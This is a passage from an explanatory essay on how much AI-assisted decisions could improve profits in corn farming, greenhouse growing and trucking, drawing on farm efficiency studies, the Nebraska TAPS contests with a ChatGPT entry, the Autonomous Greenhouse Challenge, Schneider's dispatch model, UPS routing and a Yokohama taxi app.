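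If part of the variance in efficiency among North American farms has nothing to do with decisions, and removing it leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, the average shortfall (in logarithms) shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining variance. By this rough calculation, removing 70% of the variance would cut the possible output gain from 27% to 14%, while removing 17% would cut it only to 24%. The 70% correction is probably too large for farms with good records.

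But even 14% looks too high for Illinois corn growers. It would be worth about $170 an acre, while high-return farms had a cost advantage of only $45 an acre over average farms in the same county, or less than 4% of revenue. The gap between well-run commercial crop farms and their best peers therefore seems more likely to be roughly 4% to 15% of revenue than the 27% implied by the North American average.

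### Flat payoffs

There is another reason to doubt that good farmers lose a quarter of their output through bad decisions. For many choices, being moderately wrong costs very little. Suppose that corn responds to nitrogen fertilizer as follows, where N is pounds of nitrogen per acre:

yield = 100 + 0.925N − 0.002N² bushels per acre

Corn sells for $4 a bushel and nitrogen costs $0.50 a pound, so an extra pound pays for itself if it adds at least an eighth of a bushel. After N pounds, an extra pound adds 0.925 − 0.004N bushels, which falls to one-eighth when N is 200. At that rate the field yields 205 bushels, worth $820, and the nitrogen costs $100.

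A farmer who applies 160 pounds grows 8.2 fewer bushels and loses $32.80 of revenue, but saves $20 on fertilizer. The mistake costs $12.80, or about 1.6% of revenue. Applying 240 pounds also costs $12.80, because the extra nitrogen costs $20 and the extra 1.8 bushels bring in only $7.20. In general, the loss in dollars per acre is 0.008 times the square of the error in pounds.

| Error | Nitrogen applied (pounds) | Loss per acre | Share of revenue |
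|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 or 220 | $3.20 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 160 or 240 | $12.80 | 1.6% |
| 40% | 120 or 280 | $51.20 | 6.2% |

The payoff is flat near the best rate because the last pound applied there only just pays for itself. Using one pound more or less makes almost no difference. Pannell (2006) argued in *Thinking like an economist 24* that flat payoffs have big implications for risk management, precision farming and the value of research.

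These figures also imply that most of the value of advice comes from avoiding large mistakes, which doesn't require being better than the best agronomist. If a farmer is off by 20%, a competent adviser who halves the error saves $9.60 an acre, and a perfect adviser would save only another $3.20.

The $12.80 is still worth having because it equals more than a third of the $36 an acre that the Illinois farmer expects to keep, though that budget assumes different prices. A farmer could also be 20% off on several inputs at once. With five inputs, each with a payoff as flat as this one, the loss would total about 8% of revenue if the errors didn't affect one another.

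Payoffs are flattest for choices that a farmer can adjust by degrees, such as how much seed or fertilizer to use. Other choices are closer to all or nothing. A grower who misses the start of a disease outbreak, or plants a hybrid that can't resist it, may lose much of the crop. On the Illinois land, planting corn after corn instead of after soybeans costs $65 an acre, as much as a 90-pound error in the nitrogen rate in this example. If AI finds large gains on well-run farms, they will probably come from decisions like these.

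### Varying the rate within a field

So far the example has treated the field as uniform, but in real fields the best nitrogen rate differs between sandy ridges and wet hollows. Variable-rate equipment can follow a digital map to change the amount of fertilizer or seed as the tractor moves. Setting those rates is an obvious job for an AI system, since no farmer could work out a separate rate for each of several hundred patches by hand.

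The same formula gives the maximum value of such a map. Suppose the best rate averages 200 pounds but varies across the field with a standard deviation of 40, while the response to nitrogen is otherwise the same everywhere. A farmer who applies 200 pounds throughout then loses an average of 0.008 × 40², or $12.80 an acre, compared with one who follows a perfect map. If the standard deviation is 20 pounds, the loss is $3.20 an acre, which could easily be less than the cost of the equipment and data.

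A real map has errors. If its rates typically miss the best rates by 30 pounds, those errors cost 0.008 × 30², or $7.20 an acre, and leave a gain of $5.60. If they miss by 40 pounds, the gain disappears and the farmer would do just as well with one rate for the whole field. An accurate map requires knowing how yield responds in each patch, which is hard to learn from ordinary farming because most farmers never try different rates side by side.

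The Data-Intensive Farm Management project, based at the University of Illinois, runs trials to fill this gap. Participating farmers use their own machinery to apply different rates of seed or fertilizer to randomly chosen plots across a whole field, and a monitor on the combine records each plot's yield. Random assignment matters because farmers often put more fertilizer on their better land, which makes the fertilizer look more effective than it is.

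A trial like this can be used to estimate two gains separately. The first comes from replacing the farmer's usual rate with the best single rate for the whole field, and the second from then adjusting the rate for each patch. A farmer who already uses about the best single rate can get only the second gain, and needs variable-rate equipment to do so.

These gains are hard to classify as decision headroom, because the trial produces information that nobody had before. Weather also limits how well one year's results apply to the next. A hollow that needs extra nitrogen in a wet spring, when rain washes it away, may need less in a dry one. If unpredictable weather moves the best rate by a typical 40 pounds from year to year, even a perfect planner earns an average of $12.80 an acre less than someone who knew the season's weather in advance. Better forecasts could recover some of that loss, but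 better decisions based on the same forecasts could not.

Changing the seeding rate for corn often has little effect on profit because plants with more room tend to grow larger ears, which partly makes up for having fewer plants. A system that finds the ideal number of seeds for every patch may therefore save some seed without raising the yield much.

### Why the most profitable yield is below the potential yield

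Agronomists measure how far farmers fall short by the yield gap, which is the difference between the potential yield and what farmers harvest. The potential yield is an estimate of what a crop variety could produce in a given climate with ample nutrients and no weeds, pests or disease. The estimate assumes ample water on irrigated land and takes the rainfall as given elsewhere. Unlike an efficiency score, the yield gap can reveal shortfalls that every farmer shares, because the potential yield is based on the plant's biology and not on other farms.

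But a yield gap is a poor measure of bad decisions, because the last bit of yield usually costs more than it is worth. In the nitrogen example, yield peaks at about 207 bushels an acre when the farmer applies 231 pounds. The last 31 pounds cost $15.63 and add about two bushels, worth $7.81, so a farmer who applies them to close the gap loses $7.81 an acre.

In practice the gap is much larger than two bushels, partly because the same logic applies to everything else a farmer buys. Spraying for every possible disease or hiring enough machinery to plant the whole farm on the ideal day would also raise yields but lose money. Some of the potential yield is also out of reach because a grower would have to know in spring what conditions to expect in summer. As a rule of thumb, agronomists often put the practical ceiling at around 80% of potential yield. By that standard, a farm at 80% may have no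 practical room to improve, even though its yield could in principle rise by a quarter.

The most profitable yield also depends on prices. If the price of nitrogen in the example doubled to $1 a pound, the most profitable rate would fall from 200 pounds to 169 and the yield from 205 bushels to 199. The yield gap would widen by six bushels even if the farmer made every decision perfectly.

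## What happens when AI competes with experienced growers?

Efficiency scores compare farms that differ in soil, weather and equipment. A contest can remove most of those differences by having teams manage plots in the same field. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln has run such contests, called Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), since 2017. In 2024 one team let ChatGPT make most of its decisions.

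### One field, 31 teams

UNL-TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* for 2024 describes the largest contest, for irrigated corn at North Platte in west-central Nebraska. Each team chose a corn hybrid, a seeding rate, crop insurance, a date for killing the cover crop, and how much nitrogen, water and insecticide to apply. It also decided when and how to sell the grain. University staff grew each team's corn on three randomly placed plots, totaling less than half an acre, and scaled the results up to a 3,000-acre farm. They handled everything else, such as weed control, the same way for every team, so differences in profit came from the teams' decisions or from luck.

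The best of the 31 competing teams made $178 an acre, the middle team broke even and the worst lost $155. The winner's lead over the middle team equaled 16% of the middle team's revenue. About $100 of that lead came from growing 25 more bushels an acre, $71 from selling at a higher price and $7 from lower costs. The team in eighth place, at the edge of the top quarter, made $89, or about 8% of the middle team's revenue. That is within the 4% to 15% gap that seemed likely between well-run crop farms and their best peers.

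Irrigation was the most important decision for yield, explaining 52% of the variation compared with 21% for nitrogen, according to UNL-TAPS. Grouping the teams by how much they irrigated shows that they could apply too little water or too much.

| Water applied | Teams | Average nitrogen (pounds per acre) | Average yield (bushels per acre) | Average profit per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 inches | 7 | 149 | 234 | −$51 |
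| 5 to 10 inches | 16 | 173 | 271 | $64 |
| Over 10 inches | 8 | 237 | 272 | −$30 |

The teams that watered most grew no more corn than the middle group but spent about $84 an acre more. All ten of the most profitable teams were in the middle group. The team that finished last applied a lot of nitrogen, 260 pounds an acre, but barely an inch of water, so much of the fertilizer was probably wasted. It also paid $58 an acre for insurance, when the average was $14. Small errors in these decisions reduce profit only slightly, but these errors were large enough to reduce it substantially.

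Selling decisions mattered too. Teams received between $3.88 and $4.42 a bushel, though the top figure includes an insurance payout. On an average yield, the difference is worth about $140 an acre. One team agreed in April and May to sell 400,000 bushels, about half its crop, for an average of $4.54, while grain sold on the last day of the contest brought $4.09. Corn prices usually fall between spring and harvest, so selling early reflects some skill. But nobody knew in April how far prices would fall that year, and a drought could have pushed them up.

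In a smaller contest, on land that grows corn every year, the selling price decided the winner. The most profitable team received $4.80 a bushel and made $116 an acre. A rival team grew five bushels more but sold everything at the end for $4.09 and made only $22.

### How much of the spread is luck?

Two of the teams at North Platte made almost the same decisions. They planted the same hybrid at the same rate, killed the cover crop on the same date and sprayed the same insecticide. Both used just over 190 pounds of nitrogen and about nine inches of water, and they sold their corn for the same average price. One harvested 294 bushels an acre and won the contest, while the other harvested 268 and finished twelfth, with a profit of $60.

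The winner applied more of its nitrogen at planting, while the other team saved some for June. This timing could have been worth 26 bushels, but much of the $118 difference in profit may have come from differences between the plots. Another comparison looks less noisy, since two farms that received no irrigation and only a small starter dose of nitrogen finished within about a bushel of each other, despite using different hybrids.

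The winning team's yield also overstates its skill, because the top result among many teams is likely to owe something to luck. Suppose chance differences between plots gave each team's yield a standard deviation of 8 bushels an acre. Among 31 equally skilled teams, the luckiest would typically beat the average by about 16 bushels an acre, worth nearly $70. The eighth-place team is therefore a safer guide than the winner to what better decisions could add.

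But skill clearly matters, because two teams each won the same prize two years in a row, and luck alone would seldom produce both repeats. Jamey Balthazor and Dan Fitts won the profit prize for continuous corn in 2024 and 2025, according to Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026). A team called the Rattlesnake Boys won that contest's prize for input efficiency in both years.

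The contests may still overstate how much working farmers lose through bad decisions. The entrants included students and government staff as well as farmers, and none of them risked their own money. One team tried growing corn without irrigation or nitrogen to see what would happen, which a farmer with a loan to repay probably wouldn't do.

### ChatGPT's first season

Nipuna Chamara, an engineer at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln who is not a farmer, led the AI entry with help from experts in agronomy and agricultural economics. The university's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, describes the 2024 season. The team gave ChatGPT-4o information about the soil, the weather and past performance, and asked it for decisions from planting to harvest. The researchers sometimes adjusted its advice when they had information it lacked. They also decided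 how to sell the grain.

The AI entry came seventh in yield, and its yield was statistically higher than the average for the farmers' plots. It did less well on profit and used water less efficiently than average. UNL-TAPS does not identify the AI entry, but its yield rank suggests it was one of two farms, depending on whether the ranking includes the university's own demonstration plot.

| | Farm 20 | Farm 10 | Middle team on each measure | Contest winner |
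|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (bushels per acre) | 278 | 278 | 268 | 294 |
| Profit per acre | $10 | −$43 | $0 | $178 |
| Profit rank among 31 teams | 13th | tied for 20th | 16th | 1st |

Whichever of the two farms was ChatGPT's, it beat the average yield by about 16 bushels and fell 16 short of the winner. A few teams that hardly irrigated had lowered the average, and ChatGPT was only 10 bushels ahead of the median team. On the contest's combined measure of water and nitrogen efficiency, the two farms ranked 14th and 17th of the 30 teams with scores.

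Both farms applied about 11.2 inches of water, more than any of the ten most profitable teams. This fits the researchers' report that the system lacked irrigation costs, live weather forecasts and data on how the field varied from place to place. Without the cost of water, the system couldn't calculate when another inch would cost more than it earned. ChatGPT's decisions don't explain all of the lost profit, however. Both farms sold their corn for about $4.04 a bushel. At the winner's price of $4.28, Farm 20 would have made about $80 an acre and ranked tenth.

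The university's demonstration plot is a harder standard to beat. It followed the university's recommendations and had the highest yield in the contest, 294.4 bushels an acre. It made $125 an acre even though its grain sold for only $4.09 a bushel, and would have placed third on profit. The university's best-practice plot in the continuous corn contest also had the highest yield, and would have placed second on profit. An adviser that reliably applied the university's recommendations might therefore have beaten most of the human teams in 2024 without discovering anything new. That gain would come from catching up with the best peers, and GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, did not fully achieve it.

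### A disputed win in 2025

The next year's entry had better information. According to *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), an article on the news site Farms.com, the system could look up live weather and market data and use results from past contests. Chamara's team regularly uploaded new reports and asked it specific questions. It advised them to lock in corn prices early because new tariffs were unsettling the market.

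The article reports that the team won first place for yield in the irrigated corn contest at Mead, in eastern Nebraska. IANR News' *TAPS*, the university's news page, also refers to a "winning contest entry". But Nebraska Extension's official list of winners shows a six-person team led by Dave Nelson as the yield winner at Mead, and does not name Chamara under any award.

One possible explanation is that the AI entry had the highest yield but could not receive the prize because it came from a university team. Something similar happened at North Platte in 2024, when the university's demonstration plot narrowly outyielded the farmer who received the award. If that happened here, the AI beat every human team on yield. However, the Farms.com article does not give the margin or the entry's rank on profit or input efficiency. With about 30 teams and only four small plots each, a narrow win could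 easily be luck.

Even a clear win on yield would not show that the AI farmed best. One of the 2024 teams came fourth in yield but lost $47 an acre, because it used more nitrogen and water than anyone else. The organizers also seem to value profit and efficiency more than yield. UNL-TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition-ENREEC*, the rules for the Mead contest, offers $1,500 each for profit and efficiency, and a yield prize of at most $500 that depends on the team's profit ranking.

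The advice to sell early was probably good, but people were also selling early. In a TAPS contest in Alabama that year, Alabama Extension found that the three teams that sold some of their corn before harvest averaged $3.93 to $4.15 a bushel, compared with a harvest price of $3.90.

### From fields to greenhouses

AI has a longer record of competing with growers in greenhouses, where computers already control the heating, lighting and watering. Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has held its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge four times, with teams running small greenhouse compartments remotely.

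The first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in 2018, gave each team 96 square metres of cucumbers for about three months. A team led by Microsoft Research won, and the human growers came second. The winning team's leader reported in Greenhouse Grower's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge Winner on the Power of Artificial Intelligence* that it achieved 6% higher yields and 17% higher net profit, while using less heat, water and carbon dioxide. Net profit made up half of the contest score, and the rest depended on sustainability and the AI strategy, according to Greenhouse Canada's *AAFC and Microsoft Research win international greenhouse challenge*. The other AI teams all finished behind the growers, so the winner's result doesn't show that AI in general was already better.

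In the second edition in 2020, five teams used AI to grow cherry tomatoes for six months, and all five outperformed the compartment run by human growers. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the best AI team. Still, each edition had just one human-run compartment, so the results don't show how much human growers differ or how well the best would have done. The 2022 edition switched to lettuce. An American team, Koala, made the highest net profit without using LED lights, according to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

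The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, had no human-run compartment. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025), the organizers' paper, compares the algorithms of five visiting teams with one the organizers wrote. The plants were dwarf cherry tomatoes, which growers can harvest all at once. The teams could not enter their compartments, and after the first two weeks they could no longer change their software. From then on, the algorithms controlled the temperature, light, water, carbon dioxide, plant spacing and harvest timing.

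All six algorithms made a profit under the contest's rules, which left out labor and several other business costs. People intervened a few times. One team's irrigation stopped because its algorithm misread a scale, and two teams moved their harvest dates forward by hand.

IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University, won with almost twice the runner-up's profit. The organizers' figures imply profits of roughly €0.35 per square metre per day for IDEAS and €0.18 for second place. IDEAS earned more mainly because it fitted more plants into the same space. Growers normally move potted plants apart once their leaves start to overlap, but IDEAS kept them close together until late in the season. Its costs per square metre were similar to other teams', so most of the revenue from the extra plants was profit.

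This might be an example of a whole profession making the same mistake, which efficiency scores cannot detect. Stef Maree, one of the organizers, suggested in Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) that growers may have more room to depart from standard practice than they think. But crowding caused problems that the contest didn't score. The plants became tangled and hard to move, and leaves turned yellow in several compartments. Researchers had published similar findings about dense planting shortly before the trial, and because the teams kept their code secret, it isn't clear whether the algorithm found the strategy or its designers built it in. Dwarf tomatoes are a new crop with little data, so there may be more left to discover than in corn.

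At the winner's rate, a greenhouse would produce 45 kilograms of tomatoes per square metre a year, while growers of ordinary cherry tomatoes under lights typically get 30. The organizers attribute the difference mainly to the dwarf plants, which growers can pack much more densely. Their own algorithm reached 35 kilograms despite finishing well behind IDEAS. Most of the advantage therefore comes from a different growing system and doesn't count as decision headroom.

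The organizers calculated afterwards that every team had harvested 5 to 11 days too late, and that better timing would have raised profit by 17% for IDEAS, the winner, and by 50% for the runner-up. Some of the delay was sensible caution, because the rules made a crop worthless if less than a third of its fruit was ripe. The overhead cameras also missed much of the lower fruit, so achieving the rest of the gain may require better sensors as well as better decisions.

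## How much does trucking lose to imperfect dispatch, routing and driving?

Trucking companies get much faster feedback than corn growers, because they repeat the same few decisions thousands of times a week. A dispatcher chooses which loads to accept, which truck and driver to send, and when they should arrive. Someone then picks the route, usually with software, and the driver controls the speed.

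Each decision affects a different part of the cost of running a truck. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a nonprofit that surveys carriers every year, found that trucks cost an average of $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, the most it has ever recorded (ATRI 2026). The breakdown below combines figures from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* (Lockridge 2026).

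| Cost | Cents per mile | Share | Decisions that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver wages and benefits | 102.8 | 44% | Which loads to take, how far to drive for them |
| Fuel | 48.2 | 21% | Route, speed, braking |
| Trucks and trailers | 40.4 | 17% | When to replace them, how busy to keep them |
| Repair and maintenance | 21.5 | 9% | When to service, when to replace |
| Insurance, tires, tolls and permits | 20.7 | 9% | Route, safety |

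Trucking margins are even thinner than those on Illinois farms. Truckload carriers, which fill a trailer with one customer's freight, spent $2.21 a mile in 2025 and had an operating margin of 0.4%, according to TTNews' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds*. Their margin the year before was -2.3%. The 2025 margin is a profit of about 0.9 cents a mile, so cutting costs by 1% would more than triple it. Any cheap improvement that carriers have missed must therefore be hard to find or use.

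### Empty miles

The most visible waste is empty driving. Empty miles rose to an average of 16.7% of all miles in 2024, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking's report on ATRI's survey, and ATRI describes them as still "elevated" in 2025. At the 2024 rate, a truck drives 120 miles for every 100 it drives loaded. The 20 empty miles cost up to $47, though the actual cost is a little lower because an empty truck burns less fuel.

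Even perfect dispatch would leave many trips empty. Suppose a region full of factories ships 100 truckloads a week to a region that sends only 70 back. The trucks have to go home, so 30 of the 200 trips, or 15%, must be empty whatever the dispatcher does.

Now suppose that dispatchers miss ten of the 70 possible return loads. Ten more trucks go home empty, and ten others drive out empty to collect the freight left behind. Empty trips rise to 50 of 220, or 23%. Better dispatch could eliminate 20 of the empty trips and cut total driving by 9%, but the other 30 come from the imbalance in trade. A national figure of 16.7% could therefore reflect mediocre dispatch of fairly balanced freight or excellent dispatch of unbalanced freight.

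Carriers can partly offset the imbalance by discounting return trips or by sending a truck home through a third region. This is harder with specialized equipment such as gasoline tankers, which have no cargo to pick up at a filling station.

If better matching removed a fifth of the empty miles, trucks would drive 3.3% fewer miles to deliver the same freight. A fifth is only a guess to show the rough scale.

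### Waiting, traffic and speed

Trucks also lose time at stops and in traffic. Truckload drivers spend an average of 1.71 hours at each stop, according to the same survey (Roeth, *Are you sure you know your true trucking costs?*, 2026). A load has at least two stops, so a driver can lose more than three hours per load. Traffic congestion took 1.24 billion driver hours in 2024 and cost the industry $128.2 billion (FleetOwner, *ATRI finds highway congestion costs trucking industry $128.2 billion*, 2026).

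A carrier's own decisions cause only part of these losses. The warehouse decides how quickly to unload a truck, and a customer who wants an 8 a.m. delivery in Atlanta largely commits the driver to rush-hour traffic. A good dispatcher can still negotiate better appointments or avoid the slowest warehouses.

Driving faster saves time but burns more fuel. Trucks averaged 7.43 miles per gallon in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026), and diesel averaged $3.67 a gallon. By a common rule of thumb, each mile per hour above 65 lowers a heavy truck's fuel economy by about 0.1 miles per gallon. If a truck gets 7.43 miles per gallon at 65 miles an hour, driving at 70 adds 3.6 cents in fuel and saves about four seconds per mile. Leaving aside the risk of a crash, the higher speed pays only if an hour of the truck's and driver's time is worth more than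 $32. At $5 a gallon, roughly the price in mid-2026, that threshold rises to $44.

The best speed therefore changes from trip to trip. Slowing down saves 3.6 cents a mile, or about 1.5% of a truck's costs, so a truck that would otherwise arrive early and wait at the dock should do it, but one that would miss its next load may do better to speed up. Software could calculate the best speed for every trip, which few drivers have the information to do. Smoother driving would save a little more, since a 5% improvement in fuel economy cuts total costs by about 1%.

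### Comparing carriers with one another

Economists can apply the frontier methods used on farms to trucking companies, but the work varies much more between carriers than between corn farms. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' freight in one trailer, spent $2.58 a mile in 2025, compared with $2.21 for truckload carriers. They were also more profitable, with an average margin of 11.6%, but a frontier analysis that measured output in miles would rate them as less efficient.

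Comparisons within the truckload sector are fairer. ATRI found that the average cost of buying and leasing trucks differed by only 5.1 cents a mile, or about 2% of total costs, across fleets ranging from five trucks to over 1,000. However, averages for each size group hide differences between individual companies.

Size also affects how efficient a carrier looks. A dispatcher with 1,000 trucks is more likely to have one near a new load than a dispatcher with ten, even if both are equally skilled. ATRI reports that fleets with more than 1,000 trucks had healthy margins in 2025 while most others did not. Small carriers couldn't close that gap just by choosing better among the loads and trucks they have.

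### What dispatchers gained from knowing where the trucks were

Until the 1990s, a long-haul driver stopped every three or four hours to call the office from a pay phone. Between calls, the dispatcher could only guess when the truck would be free. On-board computers changed this, and *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard, 2003) measured their effect using US Census Bureau data on individual trucks from 1992 and 1997.

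He compared trip recorders with more advanced computers. Trip recorders stored a truck's speed and stops until it returned to base. They could discourage a driver from speeding or taking unauthorized breaks, but the data came too late to help a dispatcher. The advanced computers also sent the truck's location during the trip and let the dispatcher send messages back. If trucks became busier only with the advanced computers, the likely reason was better dispatch rather than harder-working drivers.

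Hubbard also had to allow for carriers putting computers in the trucks they expected to use most, so he measured loaded miles per period in use, excluding time a truck spent at its base. By 1997, trucks with the advanced computers drove 13% more loaded miles on this measure than trucks without them. He found little sign that better monitoring of drivers had contributed to the difference.

The gain across the industry was only 3.3%, because many trucks lacked the devices. Hubbard valued this gain at about $16 billion a year. About three-quarters of the benefit came from trucks that hauled ordinary trailers long distances, for which dispatchers have the most trouble finding return loads. The benefits were larger in 1997 than in 1992, which suggests that carriers needed time to learn how to use the information.

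The 13% combines the value of the extra information with the value of the choices it allowed. Dispatchers made better choices because they knew more, but the information was worth little until someone acted on it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much could be gained from better decisions alone.

AI cannot produce the same gain again, because most long-haul trucks in the United States have had to carry electronic logging devices since the end of 2017, and dispatchers can already follow their trucks on a screen. New information could still help, such as an accurate forecast of which warehouses will be slow on a given day.

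### Schneider's dispatchers against an optimizer

The effect of better choices with the same information is harder to isolate. The closest thing to a test comes from Schneider National, one of the largest US truckload carriers, which asked researchers at Princeton University to model its long-haul fleet of more than 6,000 drivers. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Captures Fleet Operations for Schneider National* (Simão, George and colleagues, 2010) describes the result.

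A simple program can match today's drivers to today's loads at the lowest cost, but each match changes which loads a driver can take next. A driver who lives in Virginia may want a load to Chicago only if another load will be going home from there. The dispatcher often can't be sure of that, because most of next week's customers haven't called yet. If a driver has five possible loads at each step and hauls 12 loads a month, there are about 240 million possible sequences for that driver, and more than a trillion for 6,000 drivers.

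The Princeton team's solution was to put an estimated value on each driver's position after a delivery. In simplified form, the model scores each match as

score = revenue from the load − cost of moving the truck + value of the driver at the destination

Suppose one load pays $300 more than another but leaves the driver in a town with little freight, where the driver's future value is $500 lower. The model picks the load that pays less. To learn these future values, it first sets them all to zero, so it considers only the present. It then simulates a month of dispatching with random new orders and delays, uses the results to revise the values, and repeats the simulation. After dozens of rounds it has learned which places are good to end up in, much as a dispatcher learns from experience. The full model also includes bonuses and penalties for things like delivering on time and getting drivers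 home for the weekend.

As the model got better at looking ahead, its results came to resemble Schneider's actual operations, including revenue per driver. Simão and colleagues found "no evidence that we were outperforming the dispatchers." They argue that the model could not have matched the company's history so well if the dispatchers' decisions had been far from optimal.

This is good evidence against a large, easy gain, but it leaves room for a smaller one. An earlier paper on the model, *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Large-Scale Fleet Management* (Simão, Day and colleagues, 2009), explains that the goal was to match the dispatchers and "not to obtain a better solution". The model included a penalty for giving drivers loads of unusual lengths, because Schneider feared the drivers would quit. A strategy that broke with the company's habits would have scored badly. The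 team also could not calculate the best possible result for the full problem, so nobody knows how far the model and the dispatchers fell short of it.

Schneider's dispatchers were also far from typical, since they already had advanced planning software and worked for a company that had pioneered optimization in dispatch. A small carrier that works from a spreadsheet may have much more to gain, mostly by catching up with firms like Schneider.

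### Rare decisions had more room

The model saved money anyway, by improving decisions that managers make only occasionally. Schneider's management had approved a plan to give drivers more time at home. The model predicted that the plan would cost $30 million a year, far more than it was worth, and helped the company find an alternative that kept 93% of the flexibility for $6 million. The $30 million comes to $5,000 for each of 6,000 drivers, which shows how expensive a single policy mistake can be. It doesn't measure waste in the existing operation, because the plan was not yet in force.

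Other savings were smaller. Choosing better places to hire drivers raised profit by an estimated $5 million a year, or about $800 a driver. Changing the delivery times offered to customers cut late deliveries by more than half and improved margins by 4 to 10 percent, though the paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the existing margin. For a company with a 4 percent margin, a 10 percent improvement would add 10 percent of revenue on the first reading but only 0.4 percent on the second.

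This pattern fits the argument that feedback leaves less room for improvement. A dispatcher who sends a truck to the wrong place finds out the next day, but a manager who hires in the wrong state may never find out, because nobody sees how the fleet would have run with drivers who lived elsewhere. Simulation gives managers experience they could not otherwise get. In a mature company, an AI system may find more to improve in these rare decisions than in the daily ones.

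### Delivery routes at UPS and Amazon

UPS has provided the best-known figures on routing. Its ORION system, which finished its US rollout in 2016, chooses the order of a delivery driver's stops, often more than 100 a day. A driver can compare only a few of the astronomical number of possible orders, so a computer seems likely to do much better.

UPS estimates that ORION saves about 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year. Across some 55,000 drivers, that is around seven miles per driver per working day. The money is only about 1% of the revenue of UPS's US package business, which was roughly $38 billion in 2016. The gain was modest because experienced drivers had already found good routes. UPS also had to keep routes fairly consistent from day to day before the system's advice was practical. It had to correct its maps first too, so some of the saving came from better information.

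Drivers sometimes have good reasons to reject a shorter route. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a contest using thousands of routes that Amazon's drivers had driven in five American metropolitan areas. Contestants had to predict the order in which an experienced driver would make the stops, rather than find the shortest route. Amazon's premise was that drivers know things its planning software leaves out, such as where to park, which streets to avoid at certain hours and which customers are easiest to serve together.

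William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won by combining a conventional route optimizer with rules inferred from the drivers' behavior. For example, drivers tended to finish one small zone before starting the next. The program therefore won partly by allowing longer routes of the kind drivers preferred.

Comparing drivers' routes with the shortest route overstates how much routing could improve, because some of the extra distance saves time or trouble that the map doesn't show. But Amazon's contest rewarded routes that resembled the drivers' own, so it could not reveal mistakes that most drivers make. To find out which of the drivers' habits save time, Amazon would have to try different routes and record how long each one took.

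Newer dispatch products mostly address other problems. In October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that BeyondTrucks had launched a tool that checks a driver's qualifications and a truck's equipment before a load goes out, and that Motive had added AI agents that respond to fleet data by issuing maintenance orders and driver alerts. The first catches errors that a careful dispatcher would avoid, and the second reduces office work. Carriers have a reason to want both, since they cut their non-driving staff by 7.8% in 2025.

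### Taxi drivers and an AI guide

Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied AI Navi, an app that predicts where taxi customers will be and suggests a route for finding them. They looked separately at skilled and unskilled drivers in Yokohama, Japan. Drivers spent 58% of their working time, excluding breaks, looking for passengers.

A technology company gave the app to about 500 drivers in December 2019 and let them decide when to use it. The drivers tended to turn it on when business was slow, so their average search took longer with the app than without it. To allow for this, the researchers compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the district and for the hour of each day. They measured each driver's skill from searches in the two months before the trial.

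On this comparison, the app cut search time by 5%, which would save about 3% of a driver's working time, but the benefit depended heavily on the driver's skill.

| Drivers, by earlier performance | Reduction in search time |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 7.4% |
| Middle third | 6.1% |
| Highest third | About zero |

The app closed about 14% of the gap between the lowest and highest thirds of drivers. Skilled drivers followed its suggested routes about as often as the others did, so they were not simply ignoring its advice.

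The app seems to have helped the best drivers little. This result is weaker evidence that no system could help them, because AI Navi learned from recent driving records in the same city and may have discovered mainly what good drivers already knew. The estimate for skilled drivers was also imprecise, and drivers turned the app on in only 5% of searches. A much more capable system might still find customers that the best drivers miss.

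Some of the 5% improvement might also disappear if every driver had the app. Two drivers who get the same tip may compete for one passenger, so one gains what the other loses. The city gains only to the extent that passengers wait less or take more taxis. This is less of a problem when matching trucks with loads, because a truck that finds a return load avoids burning fuel on an empty trip.

### Why driverless trucks are different

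If better decisions removed a fifth of trucking's empty miles, saved 1% through routing and another 1% through speed and smoother driving, costs would fall by about 5%, or 12 cents a mile. That estimate looks fairly generous given the experience of Schneider and UPS. Driver wages and benefits cost 103 cents a mile, so a driverless truck could save several times as much even if its decisions were no better.

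Driverless trucks would not save all of the 103 cents, because they need expensive sensors, people to monitor them remotely, and often a human driver for the city streets at each end. If these cost half as much as today's drivers, the saving would be about 22% of total costs. This gain comes from replacing labor, which matters for the whole economy.

The second advantage is that a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for rest. US rules let a freight truck driver drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, followed by ten hours off. Most long-haul drivers also can't drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days. At 55 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes one driver at least 28 hours, including rest. A driverless truck could do it in about 18, plus stops for fuel. Carriers can already get close to this by sending two drivers who take turns, but they have to pay both.

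A driverless truck could also run day and night. If it drove 20 hours a day at 50 miles an hour for 250 days a year, it would cover 250,000 miles, compared with today's average of about 86,000. Carriers would save less on equipment than the extra mileage suggests, because they replace trucks after an average of 634,000 miles. The driverless truck would reach that point in two and a half years instead of more than seven.

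Removing the driver would also make dispatch easier. Much of the difficulty in Schneider's problem came from getting drivers home on time and giving each enough miles to earn a living. A truck without a driver can wait in Nevada for a week, or take whatever load comes next.

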